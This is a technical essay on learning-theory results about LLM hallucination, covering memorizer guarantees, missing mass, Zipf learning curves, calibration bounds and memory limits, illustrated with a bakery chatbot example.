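Suzuki and colleagues write in the slides that if hallucinations are a persistent problem, the cause is more likely to be insufficient or poor training data, or a suboptimal algorithm, than an innate limitation that follows from diagonal arguments. They count limits on computation as algorithmic causes. In the paper's abstract, they make the firmer claim that the inevitability results "in principle, cannot explain practical issues of LLMs".

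The case against the diagonal argument is strong. Theorem 8 is compatible with a hallucination probability of one in a trillion, so it can't by itself explain a rate of 3 percent. The slides include an actual hallucination by a University of Hong Kong chatbot about the lifts to an exit of the local station. The number of lifts is a fixed fact that a one-line program can print, so uncomputability didn't cause the error.

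The other half of the conclusion, that data or algorithms are to blame, is less informative than it sounds. This framework defines a model as the output of a training procedure run on data, so there is hardly anything else to blame if the model does badly. The two categories are so broad that they include obstacles nobody can remove, such as computability in some cases.

Consider a service that predicts whether computer programs will eventually stop, and suppose that every program has some positive probability of turning up as a question. Theorem 21 applies, so enough correct examples would make errors as rare as we like. But no program can produce an unlimited supply of correct examples from the same distribution. If one could, we could find out whether any given program stops by waiting for it to turn up among the examples and reading off the answer. That would solve the halting problem,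 which no algorithm can do. People can still settle many individual cases. If the service runs out of correct examples and makes mistakes, the immediate cause is missing data, but the data is missing because the halting problem is undecidable.

Few users ask questions of this kind, so the example doesn't show that the diagonal argument explains everyday errors. It does show that the same failure can involve both insufficient data and an uncomputable problem. The theorem assumes that correct answers are available, but for some questions the whole difficulty is finding them.

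Running time raises a similar problem. Calling an algorithm suboptimal suggests that a better one is available, which is true of a program that tries every possibility when a shortcut exists. But listing every string of length m over two letters takes at least 2^m steps, however the code is written. A system with a fixed time limit must therefore fail at this task once m is large enough, and showing this requires no diagonal argument.

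There may also be statistical limits. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* cites the positive theorem alongside a 2024 result that learning without hallucination is statistically impossible from the training data alone. The paper's own argument is about whether a different step, in which a trained model combines what it has learned to reply to a particular query, can have all the properties we want at once. The positive theorem covers how much data a memorizer needs, so it doesn't show whether this is possible.

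The slides end with the advice to just keep improving the dataset and the algorithm. This is clearly right for the station lifts, where a single table entry could correct the error. The advice may be impossible to follow for questions that nobody can answer reliably or that take too long to answer, and we can't tell from Theorem 21 how many of a chatbot's errors are on such questions.

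## How much data the guarantee needs

By the proof of Theorem 21, m training pairs are enough to meet both tolerances if

m > (2A^(n+1)/ε) · ln(A^(n+1)/ε).

where A is the size of the alphabet, ε the smaller tolerance and n a length that at most a share ε/2 of the questions exceed.

Suppose the bakery's customers type only the 26 letters and the space, so that A = 27. Suppose also that 99 percent of their questions have at most 10 characters, and that the bakery sets both tolerances at 2 percent. Then n = 10, ε = 0.02, and the calculation is:

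- A^(n+1) = 27^11 ≈ 5.56 × 10^15
- 2A^(n+1)/ε ≈ 5.56 × 10^17
- ln(A^(n+1)/ε) = ln(2.78 × 10^17) ≈ 40.2
- m > 5.56 × 10^17 × 40.2 ≈ 2.2 × 10^19

If eight billion people each typed 100 questions a day, they would need more than 75,000 years to produce that many. Ten characters is also very short. The question "How much are 4 loaves?" has 22, and with n = 22 the formula requires about 7 × 10^36 pairs, even if we keep the alphabet at 27 symbols.

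Part of this requirement arises only because the proof rounds the number of short strings up to A^(n+1). With the exact number, about 2.1 × 10^14, the requirement for 10 characters drops to 7.9 × 10^17. Most of the rest is needed because the guarantee must cover every distribution that satisfies the length bound, including one that spreads the questions evenly over all the short strings. For the bakery's original customers, half of whom ask about a single loaf, 1,000 questions were enough for a stricter guarantee.

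### No free lunch

The memorizer is a crude learner, but no learner can manage with far less data unless we assume something about the questions or the answers. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorem, a classical result of learning theory.

Take any learner and any number m of training pairs. Choose 2m different questions and let customers ask them all equally often. The training sample contains at most m of them, so at least half remain unseen. Now settle the correct answer to each question by rolling a fair die with p sides, separately for each question. The answers in the training sample carry no information about the others, so on an unseen question the learner is right with a probability of at most 1/p. Its expected hallucination probability is therefore at least

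(1/2) · (1 − 1/p) = (p − 1)/(2p).

This is an average over all possible outcomes of the dice. Some outcome must be at least as bad for the learner as the average, and that outcome gives a fixed ground truth. For yes-or-no questions (p = 2) the bound is 1/4, and it approaches 1/2 as the number of possible answers grows.

In their Theorem 27, Suzuki and colleagues apply this argument to language models. For every training procedure and every m, there are a ground truth and a query distribution for which the expected hallucination probability is at least 1/2. The bound reaches 1/2 because some training questions repeat, which leaves more than half of the questions unseen. The theorem also gives a lower bound on the probability q, over training samples, that the model hallucinates on at least a quarter of queries. The expected hallucination probability is at most q + (1 − q)/4, which can reach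 1/2 only if q is at least 1/3.

The adversary can raise the expected error above 1/2 by spreading the questions over more strings. With 100m strings instead of 2m, at least 99 percent of them remain unseen, and the expected error can come arbitrarily close to 99 percent.

No fixed amount of data is therefore enough for every distribution, so the uniform version of Theorem 21 needs a bound on the length of questions. Suzuki and colleagues don't consider this a practical problem, because a developer can easily find such a bound without knowing any grammar or meaning. The learner in the theorem fails because it has too little data, not because the ground truth is uncomputable. The ground truth matters only on finitely many questions, so a finite table could answer them all.

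### What a length bound saves

Once the developer knows a length bound, how much data is still unavoidable? Theorem 29 addresses this, but its printed statement needs a correction.

Let K(n) be the number of strings with at most n symbols, and let G(n) be the known lower bound on the probability that a question has at most n symbols. The adversary chooses as many equally likely questions as the bound allows. If these are the N shortest strings, the fraction with at most n symbols is K(n)/N, or 1 if K(n) exceeds N. This fraction must be at least G(n) for every n, so the largest possible N is the minimum of K(n)/G(n) over all n, rounded down. Applying the no-free-lunch theorem to these N questions gives an expected error of at least 1/2.

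As printed, the theorem covers every number of training pairs m up to the number of questions N. The no-free-lunch argument requires at least twice as many questions as training pairs, so it works only for m up to N/2. At m = N, the theorem is false for large N. In that case, N random draws from N equally likely questions leave about 37 percent of them unseen, and a model that memorizes correct training data answers all the others correctly.

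Suppose the bakery knows only that 99 percent of questions have at most 10 characters and that none has more than 100. With 27 symbols, N is K(10)/0.99, or about 2.2 × 10^14. No learner can then guarantee an expected error below 1/2 with fewer than about 1.1 × 10^14 training pairs. This is far fewer than the 2.2 × 10^19 pairs that suffice, but still more than the bakery could collect, even for an error rate of one half.

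The lower bound is sensitive to what the bakery knows about short questions. If it also knows that half of all questions have at most 3 characters, N drops to K(3)/0.5, which is 40,880, and the theorem rules out only samples of up to 20,440 pairs. But 20,440 pairs may still be too few for a low error rate. If half the customers type a single letter and the other half spread their questions evenly over all strings of up to 10 characters, even 10^14 pairs would leave an expected error above 1/4 under the worst ground truth.

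Suzuki and colleagues reply that these figures do not show how much data language models need in practice. The proofs assume that every answer is independent of the others and that customers type all short strings equally often. In reality, hardly anyone types "qzv xkjw", and the price of four loaves is a good clue to the price of five. They conclude that theorists should assume more about language, and that a learner that ignores its structure can do no better than a memorizer in the worst case. They admit that it is hard to find assumptions that are both mathematically convenient and true of natural language.

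This defence is fair, but it limits the use of Theorem 21. The theorem avoids assumptions about language in order to rebut the diagonal argument under the same conditions. Its data requirement therefore can't be used to estimate how much data a real chatbot needs.

### Estimating what the sample missed

For a single fixed distribution, the required amount of data can be much smaller. It depends on the missing mass, the total probability of the questions that did not appear in the training sample. A question s with probability μ(s) is absent from m random draws with probability (1 − μ(s))^m, so the expected missing mass is

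E(m) = Σ μ(s) · (1 − μ(s))^m,

where the sum is over all strings. With correct training data, this is also the memorizer's expected hallucination probability, provided the empty string is never an acceptable answer.

The formula requires μ, which the bakery doesn't know. It can still estimate the missing mass from its own records with the Good–Turing method, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the share of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once.

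Suppose the first ten questions concern orders of

1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 4, 3 and 1 loaves.

Only the order for four loaves occurs once among the ten orders, so the estimate is 1/10. The denominator is the sample size, not the number of different orders, which is four. The true missing mass is the probability of an order for more than four loaves, which is 1/16, or about 6 percent.

If one of the ten questions is removed from the record, it is new to a chatbot trained on the other nine only if it occurs once in the full record. The fraction of the ten questions for which this is true is the Good–Turing estimate, so the estimate is correct on average for the missing mass after nine questions. With ten questions it is very rough, since one more or one fewer single occurrence changes it by ten percentage points. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* recounts an earlier result that, for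 any distribution, the error with m questions is with high probability at most of the order of 1/√m, apart from logarithmic factors. A record of a million questions therefore gives a good estimate of how often a memorizer would meet a new one, even though nobody knows which questions are missing.

### How slowly a memorizer can improve

The guarantee needs little data for the bakery's original customers because the probabilities halve with each additional loaf. E(m), the expected missing mass after m questions, is then about 1.44/m, so about 144 questions bring it down to 1 percent.

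Many real frequencies decline much more slowly. They often follow a power law, also called a Zipf distribution, in which the k-th most common item has probability

μ_k = C · k^(−s),

with s above 1 and C chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. The closer s is to 1, the more probability rare items have. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, works out how the error of a memorizer falls in this case. Replacing the sum by an integral, and (1 − μ)^m by the nearly equal e^(−mμ), gives

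E(m) ≈ ∫ C x^(−s) · e^(−m C x^(−s)) dx, for x from 0 to infinity.

Now substitute u = m C x^(−s). The integral becomes

E(m) ≈ (1/m) · ((mC)^(1/s) / s) · ∫ u^(−1/s) e^(−u) du,

and the last factor is the gamma function Γ at 1 − 1/s. Collecting the powers of m,

E(m) ≈ (C^(1/s) / s) · Γ(1 − 1/s) · m^(−(1 − 1/s)).

For s = 2, C is 6/π² ≈ 0.608 and the formula reduces to 0.691/√m, so the expected error falls to 1 percent at about m = 4,800 samples. For s = 1.1, C is about 0.0945 and the formula is 1.118 · m^(−1/11). Reaching 1 percent takes 111.8^11 samples, or about 3.4 × 10^22.

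| Exponent s | Data needed to halve the error | Samples for 10% | Samples for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as much | about 50 | 4,800 |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 830 | 830,000 |
| 1.2 | 64 times | 1.8 million | 1.8 trillion |
| 1.1 | 2,048 times | 340 billion | 3.4 × 10^22 |

Hutter's constants differ slightly because he sets C to s − 1, which makes the integral of the probabilities, rather than their sum, equal to 1. For s = 2, this raises the 1 percent figure to about 7,900, but the exponent of m is the same.

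Hutter wanted to explain why the errors of neural networks often fall as a power of the amount of data. He calls his model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning, but suggests that it captures a true reason for the pattern. The pattern alone can't confirm this, because a network whose error follows a power law isn't necessarily memorizing. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) points out that power-law learning curves also arise in kernel regression, a method that estimates new values from similar examples.

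The missing mass can fall even more slowly than it does under a power law. If μ_k is proportional to 1/(k · (ln k)²), starting from k = 2, the missing mass falls roughly as 1/ln m. To halve its error, the bakery would then have to square the size of its record, for instance from a million questions to a trillion.

Better learning algorithms don't avoid this problem either. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) studies how fast the error on yes-or-no questions can fall as the number of training examples, m, grows and the distribution stays fixed. It proves that, apart from trivial cases, the best achievable rate for any set of possible ground truths is exponential, proportional to 1/m, or arbitrarily slow.

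The set of all possible ground truths on strings belongs to the slow group. For any learner and any sequence of error rates that falls to zero, however slowly, there is a single distribution of questions and answers for which the learner's expected error is at least as high as the sequence at infinitely many sample sizes. The error still approaches zero if the learner is a memorizer, as Theorem 21 requires. But a developer who knows nothing about the questions or the answers can't predict how much data it will take for the error to become small.

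### What people actually ask

Search engines have the longest record of real questions. Xie and O'Hallaron (2002), in *Locality in Search Engine Queries and Its Implications for Caching*, found that query frequencies in two search logs followed a Zipf distribution. The Noisy Channel's *The Long Tail of Search* (2008) gives figures from the web-traffic company Hitwise, in which the 100 most common search terms made up 5.7 percent of searches, the top 1,000 10.6 percent and the top 10,000 18.5 percent. A power law fitted to these figures has an exponent of about 0.75. The formula doesn't cover this case, because the probabilities in an infinite list have a finite total only if the exponent s is above 1. The curve must therefore become steeper beyond the top 10,000 terms, and the missing mass of a large sample depends on that unmeasured part.

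For chatbots, much of the evidence comes from work on semantic caches, which store a model's answers and reuse them for similar questions. A semantic cache is a memorizer that accepts near matches. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025) cites earlier work for an exponent of about 1.2 for questions about code and documentation, and adds that the top 10 percent of queries account for 45 percent of traffic. These figures are inconsistent, because with an exponent of 1.2 and 1,000 different questions, the top 10 percent would account for about 83 percent of traffic, and the share would be higher with more questions. The exponent is therefore weak evidence, but if it were right, a memorizer would need 1.8 trillion samples to reach 1 percent, as the table shows.

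Queries in ordinary conversation seem to repeat less often. *SCALM* (2024) found that answers to similar queries could be reused for only 4.5 percent of queries in one collection of chatbot conversations and 7.5 percent in another. Individual users repeat themselves more often. In a sample of over 27,000 queries from 20 ChatGPT users, *MeanCache* (2024) found that, on average, 31 percent of a user's queries closely resembled one of their own earlier queries. These percentages depend on how similar two queries must be to count as a match, so they are not directly comparable, and none gives a reliable value of s for chatbots.

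Accepting near matches also reintroduces wrong answers. A memorizer with correct data never gives a wrong price, but a cache may answer a question about rye with the price of white bread. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, measured this trade-off on 120,000 queries from a search log. A cache with a fixed similarity threshold answered 23.2 percent of queries from its store, but gave wrong answers to more than 1 percent of all queries. Their own system kept wrong answers below 1 percent and answered 6.9 percent from its store. Better matching could raise the share answered correctly, since a rule chosen with hindsight did several times better than an earlier cache they tested.

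### Prices and birthdays

A model that generalizes can treat different wordings as the same question. "How much are 4 loaves?" and "price of four loaves pls" then count as one item, so the relevant missing mass is that of the facts people ask about rather than the strings they type. Hutter considers a learner that similarly groups inputs sharing an answer. If the groups are fixed in advance, his analysis nearly applies to them. He thinks it more plausible that a learner has to discover the groups from the data, which would change how fast the error falls.

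Rules reduce the data needed by far more, because they also answer questions that nobody has recorded in any wording. Suppose the bakery charges a pounds a loaf plus b pounds for a bag, where a is a whole number from 1 to 10 and b is a whole number from 0 to 9. This gives 100 possible rules. Two different rules agree on at most one order size, and no order size accounts for more than half of the original customers, so a wrong rule gives the wrong price to at least half of them. The probability that a particular wrong rule fits m random questions is therefore at most (1/2)^m. The probability that any of the 99 wrong rules fits is at most 99 · (1/2)^m, which is less than 1 in 10,000 after 20 questions.

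With 20 questions, a chatbot that adopts whichever rule fits its records is almost certain to be right about every possible order. A memorizer with the same 20 questions has an expected error of about 7 percent. Bousquet and colleagues use this argument to show that the error can fall exponentially whenever the set of possible ground truths is finite.

Less data is enough only because we assume that the real prices follow one of the 100 rules. If the bakery sells a dozen loaves for £30, then until a record of that offer is added to the data, a chatbot that has learned "£3 a loaf" will quote £36, while a memorizer would return nothing.

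Some facts follow no rule that a model could learn. A million recorded birthdays, for example, reveal almost nothing about another person's birthday. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* calls such facts arbitrary, giving the example of what someone ate for lunch on a given day, and contrasts them with systematic facts such as 572 < 120523. It finds no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts wrong, because the training data can reveal the rule behind them.

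The dice in the no-free-lunch proof model birthdays well, though they model prices poorly. If we ignore leap years and seasonal variation, each birthday is a roll of a 365-sided die, so a guess about an unseen birthday has a 1/365 chance of being right. Therefore, if people ask only for birthdays and the ground truth doesn't accept "I don't know", the expected hallucination probability of any learner, including a neural network, is at least 364/365 times the expected missing mass.

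Arbitrary facts aren't necessarily rare, however. The title of a journal article follows no rule, but it usually appears in several places, such as the author's CV, the university's website and indexes. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* therefore predicts a low missing mass for article references, except very recent ones. If so, missing data would not explain most invented references. The paper suggests limited capacity as another possible cause, because a model's weights have to encode many kinds of information besides titles.

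## Theorems that do bound the rate

Unlike the diagonal arguments, Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* derives a lower bound on how often a model states falsehoods about arbitrary facts such as birthdays. The bound requires several assumptions about the world and the model, some of which don't hold for the assistants people use.

### A world picked at random

Suppose the bakery also publishes a one-line post about each sale, such as "Maria bought a rye loaf on 3 May because she had guests". A language model learns from these posts and then writes its own without a prompt.

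Kalai and Vempala call each plausible statement of this kind a factoid, whether it is true or false. Two posts that word the same claim differently contain the same factoid. The probability that a random post by the bakery contains factoid y is p(y), and the probability that a random post by the model does is g(y). The facts, F, are the factoids the bakery might post, those with p(y) > 0. All other factoids are hallucinations and form the set H. The model's hallucination rate is g(H), the probability that its next post contains a hallucination. A post that makes no claim does not count as a hallucination.

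The proof treats the world itself as random. Chance first picks the facts and their probabilities, and then picks n training posts independently of each other. There are four main assumptions:

- Every training post is true and contains at most one factoid.
- False factoids vastly outnumber true ones, so that |F| ≤ e^(−s) · |H| for some large s.
- Given the training posts, every unseen factoid is equally likely to be true.
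- Given the training posts, every unseen factoid has the same expected value of p.

Someone who has read all the training posts then has no reason to believe one unseen factoid more than another. Real posts meet this condition only roughly. If Maria buys one loaf a day, a post about her rye loaf rules out a white loaf on the same day. The theorem still holds with such patterns if no unseen factoid exceeds the average by more than a factor r in either respect, but one error term in the bound grows by a factor of r.

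### What calibration means here

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of the days for which she forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain. A model that writes text is calibrated if, for every probability z, the average of p over all the factoids to which the model gives probability z is also z. Here p is how often the bakery posts a factoid, not how likely the factoid is to be true.

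For example, suppose there are a million factoids. The bakery reposts ten favourites with probability 5 percent each and posts 500 other facts with probability 0.1 percent each. Here are three possible models.

| Model | What it writes | Calibrated | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | every factoid exactly as often as the bakery does | yes | 0 |
| B | the ten favourites 5% of the time each, otherwise any of the remaining 999,990 factoids with equal probability | yes | just under 50% |
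| C | only the ten favourites, 10% of the time each | no | 0 |

Model B is calibrated because the remaining factoids have a total probability of one half under both p and g, so p and g have the same average over them. This holds even though only 500 of them are true.

Miscalibration, written Mis, compares g with a version of p that is averaged within each group of factoids the model treats alike. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that these two distributions give to the same set of factoids. Mis is 0 for models A and B and 1/2 for model C.

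Model A shows that calibration alone doesn't force a model to hallucinate. But if the training posts contain only the ten favourites, building model A requires picking the right 500 out of 999,990 factoids that look equally plausible, while building model B doesn't. The theorem shows that in almost every world, a learner that stays calibrated ends up with something like model B.

### The bound and a worked case

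Let MF be the share of training posts whose factoid occurs exactly once in the training data. This is the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, and Kalai and Vempala call it the monofact estimate. For every training procedure, with probability at least 1 − δ over the world and the training posts,

g(H) ≥ MF − Mis − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

The proof has three steps. First, a calibrated model gives the unseen factoids about as much total probability as the bakery does, which is the missing mass, and miscalibration can reduce this by at most Mis. Second, hardly any unseen factoids are true and the learner can't tell which, so on average at most a share e^(−s) of the model's output consists of unseen truths. Third, Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average, turns the averages into a statement about nearly all worlds and produces the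 term with e^(−s)/δ. The last term accounts for the error in the Good–Turing estimate.

Suppose the bakery has published a million posts and half of them contain a factoid that occurs only once. Suppose also that there is one fact for every million false factoids, that the model's miscalibration is 5 percent, and that we want 99 percent confidence. Then:

- MF = 0.5
- Mis = 0.05
- 3e^(−s)/δ = 3 × 10^(−6)/0.01 = 0.0003
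- √(6 ln(6/δ)/n) = √(6 × 6.40/10^6) ≈ 0.0062

The hallucination rate is therefore at least 0.5 − 0.05 − 0.0003 − 0.0062, or about 44 percent.

Kalai and Vempala construct a nearly calibrated model whose hallucination rate never exceeds MF, so no proof could raise the lower bound much above MF. The model gives all seen factoids equal probabilities that add up to 1 − MF, and all unseen factoids equal probabilities that add up to MF. With a million posts, its miscalibration is at most 0.7 percent, with 99 percent confidence. In the example, it hallucinates at most 50 percent of the time, and the lower bound for a miscalibration of 0.7 percent is 48.6 percent.

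A model that only repeats training posts has a hallucination rate of zero. It assigns no probability to unseen factoids, so its miscalibration is at least the missing mass. The right-hand side of the bound is therefore almost always zero or negative, which is consistent with the memorizer of Suzuki and colleagues.

Calibration is also a much stronger requirement than accurate prediction, and a low log loss, the quantity that training usually minimizes, doesn't imply a high hallucination rate. Kalai and Vempala modify any model so that it writes the word "yay" 99 percent of the time and behaves as before otherwise. The new model hallucinates less than 1 percent of the time, but its log loss rises by at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits per document, which is little for a long text.

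### Perfect data, but not all of it

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli say the theorem holds even with perfect training data, while Suzuki and colleagues say it concerns training data that differ from the world. The original paper supports the first description. Its training posts contain no errors and come from the same distribution p that defines the facts, and the world doesn't change after training.

The second description is right only in that the training sample is incomplete. If the training posts contained every fact, the missing mass would be zero and the theorem would not guarantee any hallucinations. The bound depends on the facts missing from the training data, so correcting the existing posts would not lower it.

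### An experiment with facts seen once

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how the three quantities in the bound move together. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The training data were 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They controlled the share of records that occurred only once by changing how often records repeated. As this share rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 percent.

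That is only half the once-seen share. This is consistent with the theorem if miscalibration is large, and miscalibration rose with the once-seen share in the experiment.

They then fine-tuned four small transformers (two T5 and two GPT-2 models) on 10,000 synthetic biographies. In one test with the smallest T5 model, 27.65 percent of the training data was facts that appeared only once. Repeating 5 percent of the examples ten times in the last stage of training raised miscalibration and cut hallucination by about 40 percent. The model's error rate at completing a particular fact stayed roughly the same as before the repetition. Without the repetition, that error rate kept falling slowly, but hallucination remained higher.

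Late repetition had the opposite effect on both GPT-2 models, which hallucinated more. Repetition at the start of training reduced their hallucination by 8 to 10 percent but left the T5 models' final hallucination rates unchanged. Repeating examples at both stages helped none of the four models. These results are consistent with the theorem, because higher miscalibration lowers the lower bound on the hallucination rate, but the actual rate can still rise or fall.

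### Outputs and questions

Miao and Kearns measured errors in free writing separately from errors on prompted facts, and found that a model can do well on one and badly on the other. The theorem bounds only the rate of errors in free writing, g(H), which is averaged over what the model writes unprompted. The hallucination probability HP is averaged over what customers ask.

Suppose the bakery's model, when unprompted, writes about sales 60 percent of the time and about prices 40 percent of the time. Half of its claims about sales are false and all its prices are right, so 30 percent of its output is hallucinated. Now suppose 95 percent of customers ask for prices and 5 percent ask who bought what, and the model answers half of the sales questions wrong. HP is then 2.5 percent. If every customer asked about sales, HP would be 50 percent.

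The two rates can differ as much as possible. A model that only writes "yay" never hallucinates in the theorem's sense, but it gets every question about prices wrong.

Prompts can raise or lower the hallucination rate. Kalai and Vempala note that a model need not hallucinate if the prompt contains the facts. But a prompt such as "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named" may have no true completion except a retraction. If every user typed that prompt, a model that otherwise rarely hallucinates could be wrong every time.

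Kalai and colleagues extended the theory to prompts in 2025. They compare writing a response with the simpler task of judging whether a given response is valid. As Miao and Kearns summarize the result, the hallucination rate is at least twice the error rate on the judging task, minus terms for calibration. For example, if judging responses by the model's own probabilities gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, the model hallucinates at least 20 percent of the time, minus those terms. Averaging over prompts brings the theorem closer to HP, but the two rates measure the same thing only if the theorem's prompts have the same distribution as users' questions.

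Both theorems depend on calibration, which a real assistant can lose after its initial training on text. When OpenAI trained GPT-4 further with reinforcement learning, partly to reduce hallucination, its calibration on a multiple-choice exam got worse. This result is only indirect evidence, because the exam measures a different kind of calibration from the one in the theorems.

Declining to answer violates the calibration assumption more directly. Writers rarely interrupt a document to say they don't know something, so a model calibrated to their documents rarely does either. If an assistant instead declines whenever it would have produced an unseen factoid, its miscalibration is at least the missing mass, and the lower bound disappears.

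In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala proposes a scoring rule meant to stop tests from rewarding guesses over refusals. A correct answer gets 1 point, admitting uncertainty gets 0, and an error gets a negative score. With a penalty of 3 points, a guess that is right with probability c scores c − 3(1 − c) on average, so guessing scores better than admitting uncertainty only if c is above 75 percent. He also proposes that evaluations state the penalty openly.

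### Giving up calibration

The calibration bound doesn't apply to a miscalibrated model, but such a model can still hallucinate often. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask what makes hallucination unavoidable under almost the same assumptions about the world as that bound. They separate whether a model hallucinates at all from how often it does, and attribute the former to a property they call innovation, which means giving positive probability to statements that weren't in the training data.

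A model that hallucinates must innovate, because all training statements are true and every hallucination is therefore an unseen statement. For the converse, let K be the largest possible number of true statements and |U| the number of unseen statements. All unseen statements are equally likely to be true and at most K are, so any unseen statement the model might write is true with probability at most K/|U|. An innovating model therefore hallucinates with probability at least 1 − K/|U|, where the probability is over the possible worlds. Das and Srivastava call this an "almost characterization" of hallucination because an innovating model can still avoid hallucinating, with a small probability of at most K/|U|.

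They also prove that a calibrated model must innovate whenever any fact is missing from its training data. This result implies the existence claim in the calibration theorem.

For the rate, let g(U) be the probability that the model writes an unseen statement. There are two lower bounds:

- With probability at least 1 − δ, g(H) ≥ g(U) · (1 − K/(δ|U|)).
- With probability at least 1 − K/|U|, g(H) ≥ g(U)/(K + 1).

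If there are a million true statements and a trillion unseen ones, and a model writes an unseen statement half the time, the first bound puts its rate of false statements at 49.995 percent or more, with 99 percent confidence. Nearly every unseen statement it writes is therefore false. The second bound holds with 99.9999 percent confidence, but it becomes tiny as K grows.

| True statements K | Second bound when g(U) = 50% |
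|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 22 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 million | about 1 in 2 million |
| 1 billion | about 1 in 2 billion |

The second bound is so low because its proof allows for the very unlikely case where the model spreads its new output evenly over K + 1 unseen statements and K of them happen to be true, leaving only one hallucination.

The second bound also adds very little confidence. The first bound already gives g(U)/(K + 1) when δ is (K + 1)/|U|. The second gives the same value with a failure probability of K/|U|, which is lower by only one in a trillion in the example. If we accept a failure probability of 2K/|U|, or two in a million, the first bound gives 25 percent instead of one in two million.

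The main advantage of Das and Srivastava's bounds is that they need fewer assumptions, and they don't assume that unseen statements have equal expected probabilities. Without that assumption, the calibration theorem has an error term of K(n + 1)/(δ|U|). With n at one million training statements and the other numbers above, this term is about 100, which makes the bound useless. Das and Srivastava's bounds don't contain n, but more data can still help because it may lower the innovation rate.

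The remaining assumption, that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, fails for an assistant that learns rules. Once a model has learned that loaves cost £3 each, its price for 37 loaves is probably right even if no training text contains it. Kalai and Vempala exclude such systematic facts. Das and Srivastava include any text a model can produce in their set of statements, but they define a fact as something the source of the training data might contain. If the source never includes a price for 37 loaves, the correct price counts as a hallucination under their definition.

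The theorem still holds when an assistant declines to answer. "I don't know" isn't an innovation if it occurs in the training data, so an assistant that declines more often has a lower g(U), which lowers the minimum hallucination rate the theorem guarantees.

Das and Srivastava tested the connection on simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, and found that the share of new outputs closely tracked the share judged to be hallucinations. The judges assessed only whether an output was a review, not whether it was true, so the test is weak evidence about factual errors.

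*No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2024) also shows, without assuming calibration, that hallucination is unavoidable, using a framework based on learning theory. Any such result needs some other requirement on the learner, because a program that only repeats true statements from its training data never makes an error, even though it is not calibrated. An assistant that is allowed to decline rather than produce something new can avoid hallucinating in the same way.

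### New statements that might be true

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that the original assumptions leave practically no room for discovery. If every unseen statement is almost certainly false, a model that proposes a new material is almost certainly wrong. They therefore add a group of promising candidates, each of which is true with a probability between α and β given the training data. The other unseen statements remain almost certainly false.

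The expected ratio of truths to falsehoods among the promising candidates that a model writes is then between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If each candidate has a 20 to 50 percent chance of being true, the model produces on average between one and four falsehoods for every truth. A model that proposes no candidates avoids these falsehoods but makes no discoveries.

Under further assumptions about calibration, Uzunoglu and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on discovery that also rise with the once-seen share. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and found that training data with more once-seen facts led to more discoveries. Choosing training data only to minimize hallucination might therefore make a model less useful for research.

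### Too little memory

All the bounds so far concern statements missing from the training data. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, rule out this source of error by assuming that the model has seen every fact, or equivalently that anything unseen counts as false. They show that a model can still make confident errors because it has too little memory for what it has seen.

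Suppose the bakery gives each of its 1,000 regular customers a loyalty card with a random nine-digit number. To tell valid numbers from invalid ones, the chatbot gives each number a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be valid. Training uses log loss, which penalizes low scores for valid numbers and high scores for invalid ones. There is no rule to learn, so the chatbot has to store information about the particular numbers.

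One might expect a model with limited memory to forget some valid numbers or give uncertain scores. Guo and Li prove that this isn't the best use of the memory when valid numbers are very rare among the possible ones. The optimal model gives all valid numbers the same high score. It gives most invalid numbers a score of 0, but it gives a fraction q of them exactly the same score as the valid ones. The memory this requires is

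log₂(1/q) bits per valid number.

To see why, imagine storing a ten-bit fingerprint of each card number instead of the number itself. A random invalid number has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the fingerprint it is compared with. Without the original numbers, we can't tell an invalid number that matches from a valid one. A twenty-bit fingerprint lowers the chance of a match to about 1 in a million.

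Suzuki and colleagues' memorizer avoids these errors because its table can grow without limit. An ordinary list of the 1,000 numbers needs about 30 bits per number, or four kilobytes, and even the most compact exact record needs about 21 bits per number. Any computer has this much memory, but the theorem concerns how much information about these facts training stores in the weights. Guo and Li argue that this can be far less than the model's size suggests, because the same weights are also needed for language and reasoning.

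The fraction q differs from both the share of outputs that are wrong and the share of queries answered wrongly. With ten bits per card, the chatbot accepts about 977,000 invalid numbers out of a billion possible ones. If it wrote out accepted numbers at random, 99.9 percent of them would be invalid. But if 1 percent of customers type a random invalid number and the rest type a valid one, only about one customer in 100,000 gets a wrong answer.

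Declining can change the errors considerably, though it doesn't remove the limit. Raising the score needed for acceptance doesn't help the optimal model above, because valid cards and matching invalid ones have the same score, so any threshold accepts both or rejects both. The chatbot has to use its memory differently from the start. With an average of ten bits per card, it could store nothing about half the cards and twenty-bit fingerprints of the rest. This would turn away half the customers with valid cards, but it would reduce false acceptances from 1 in 1,024 to about one in a million. By Guo and Li's formula for yes-or-no decisions, the best possible rate is about one in four million.

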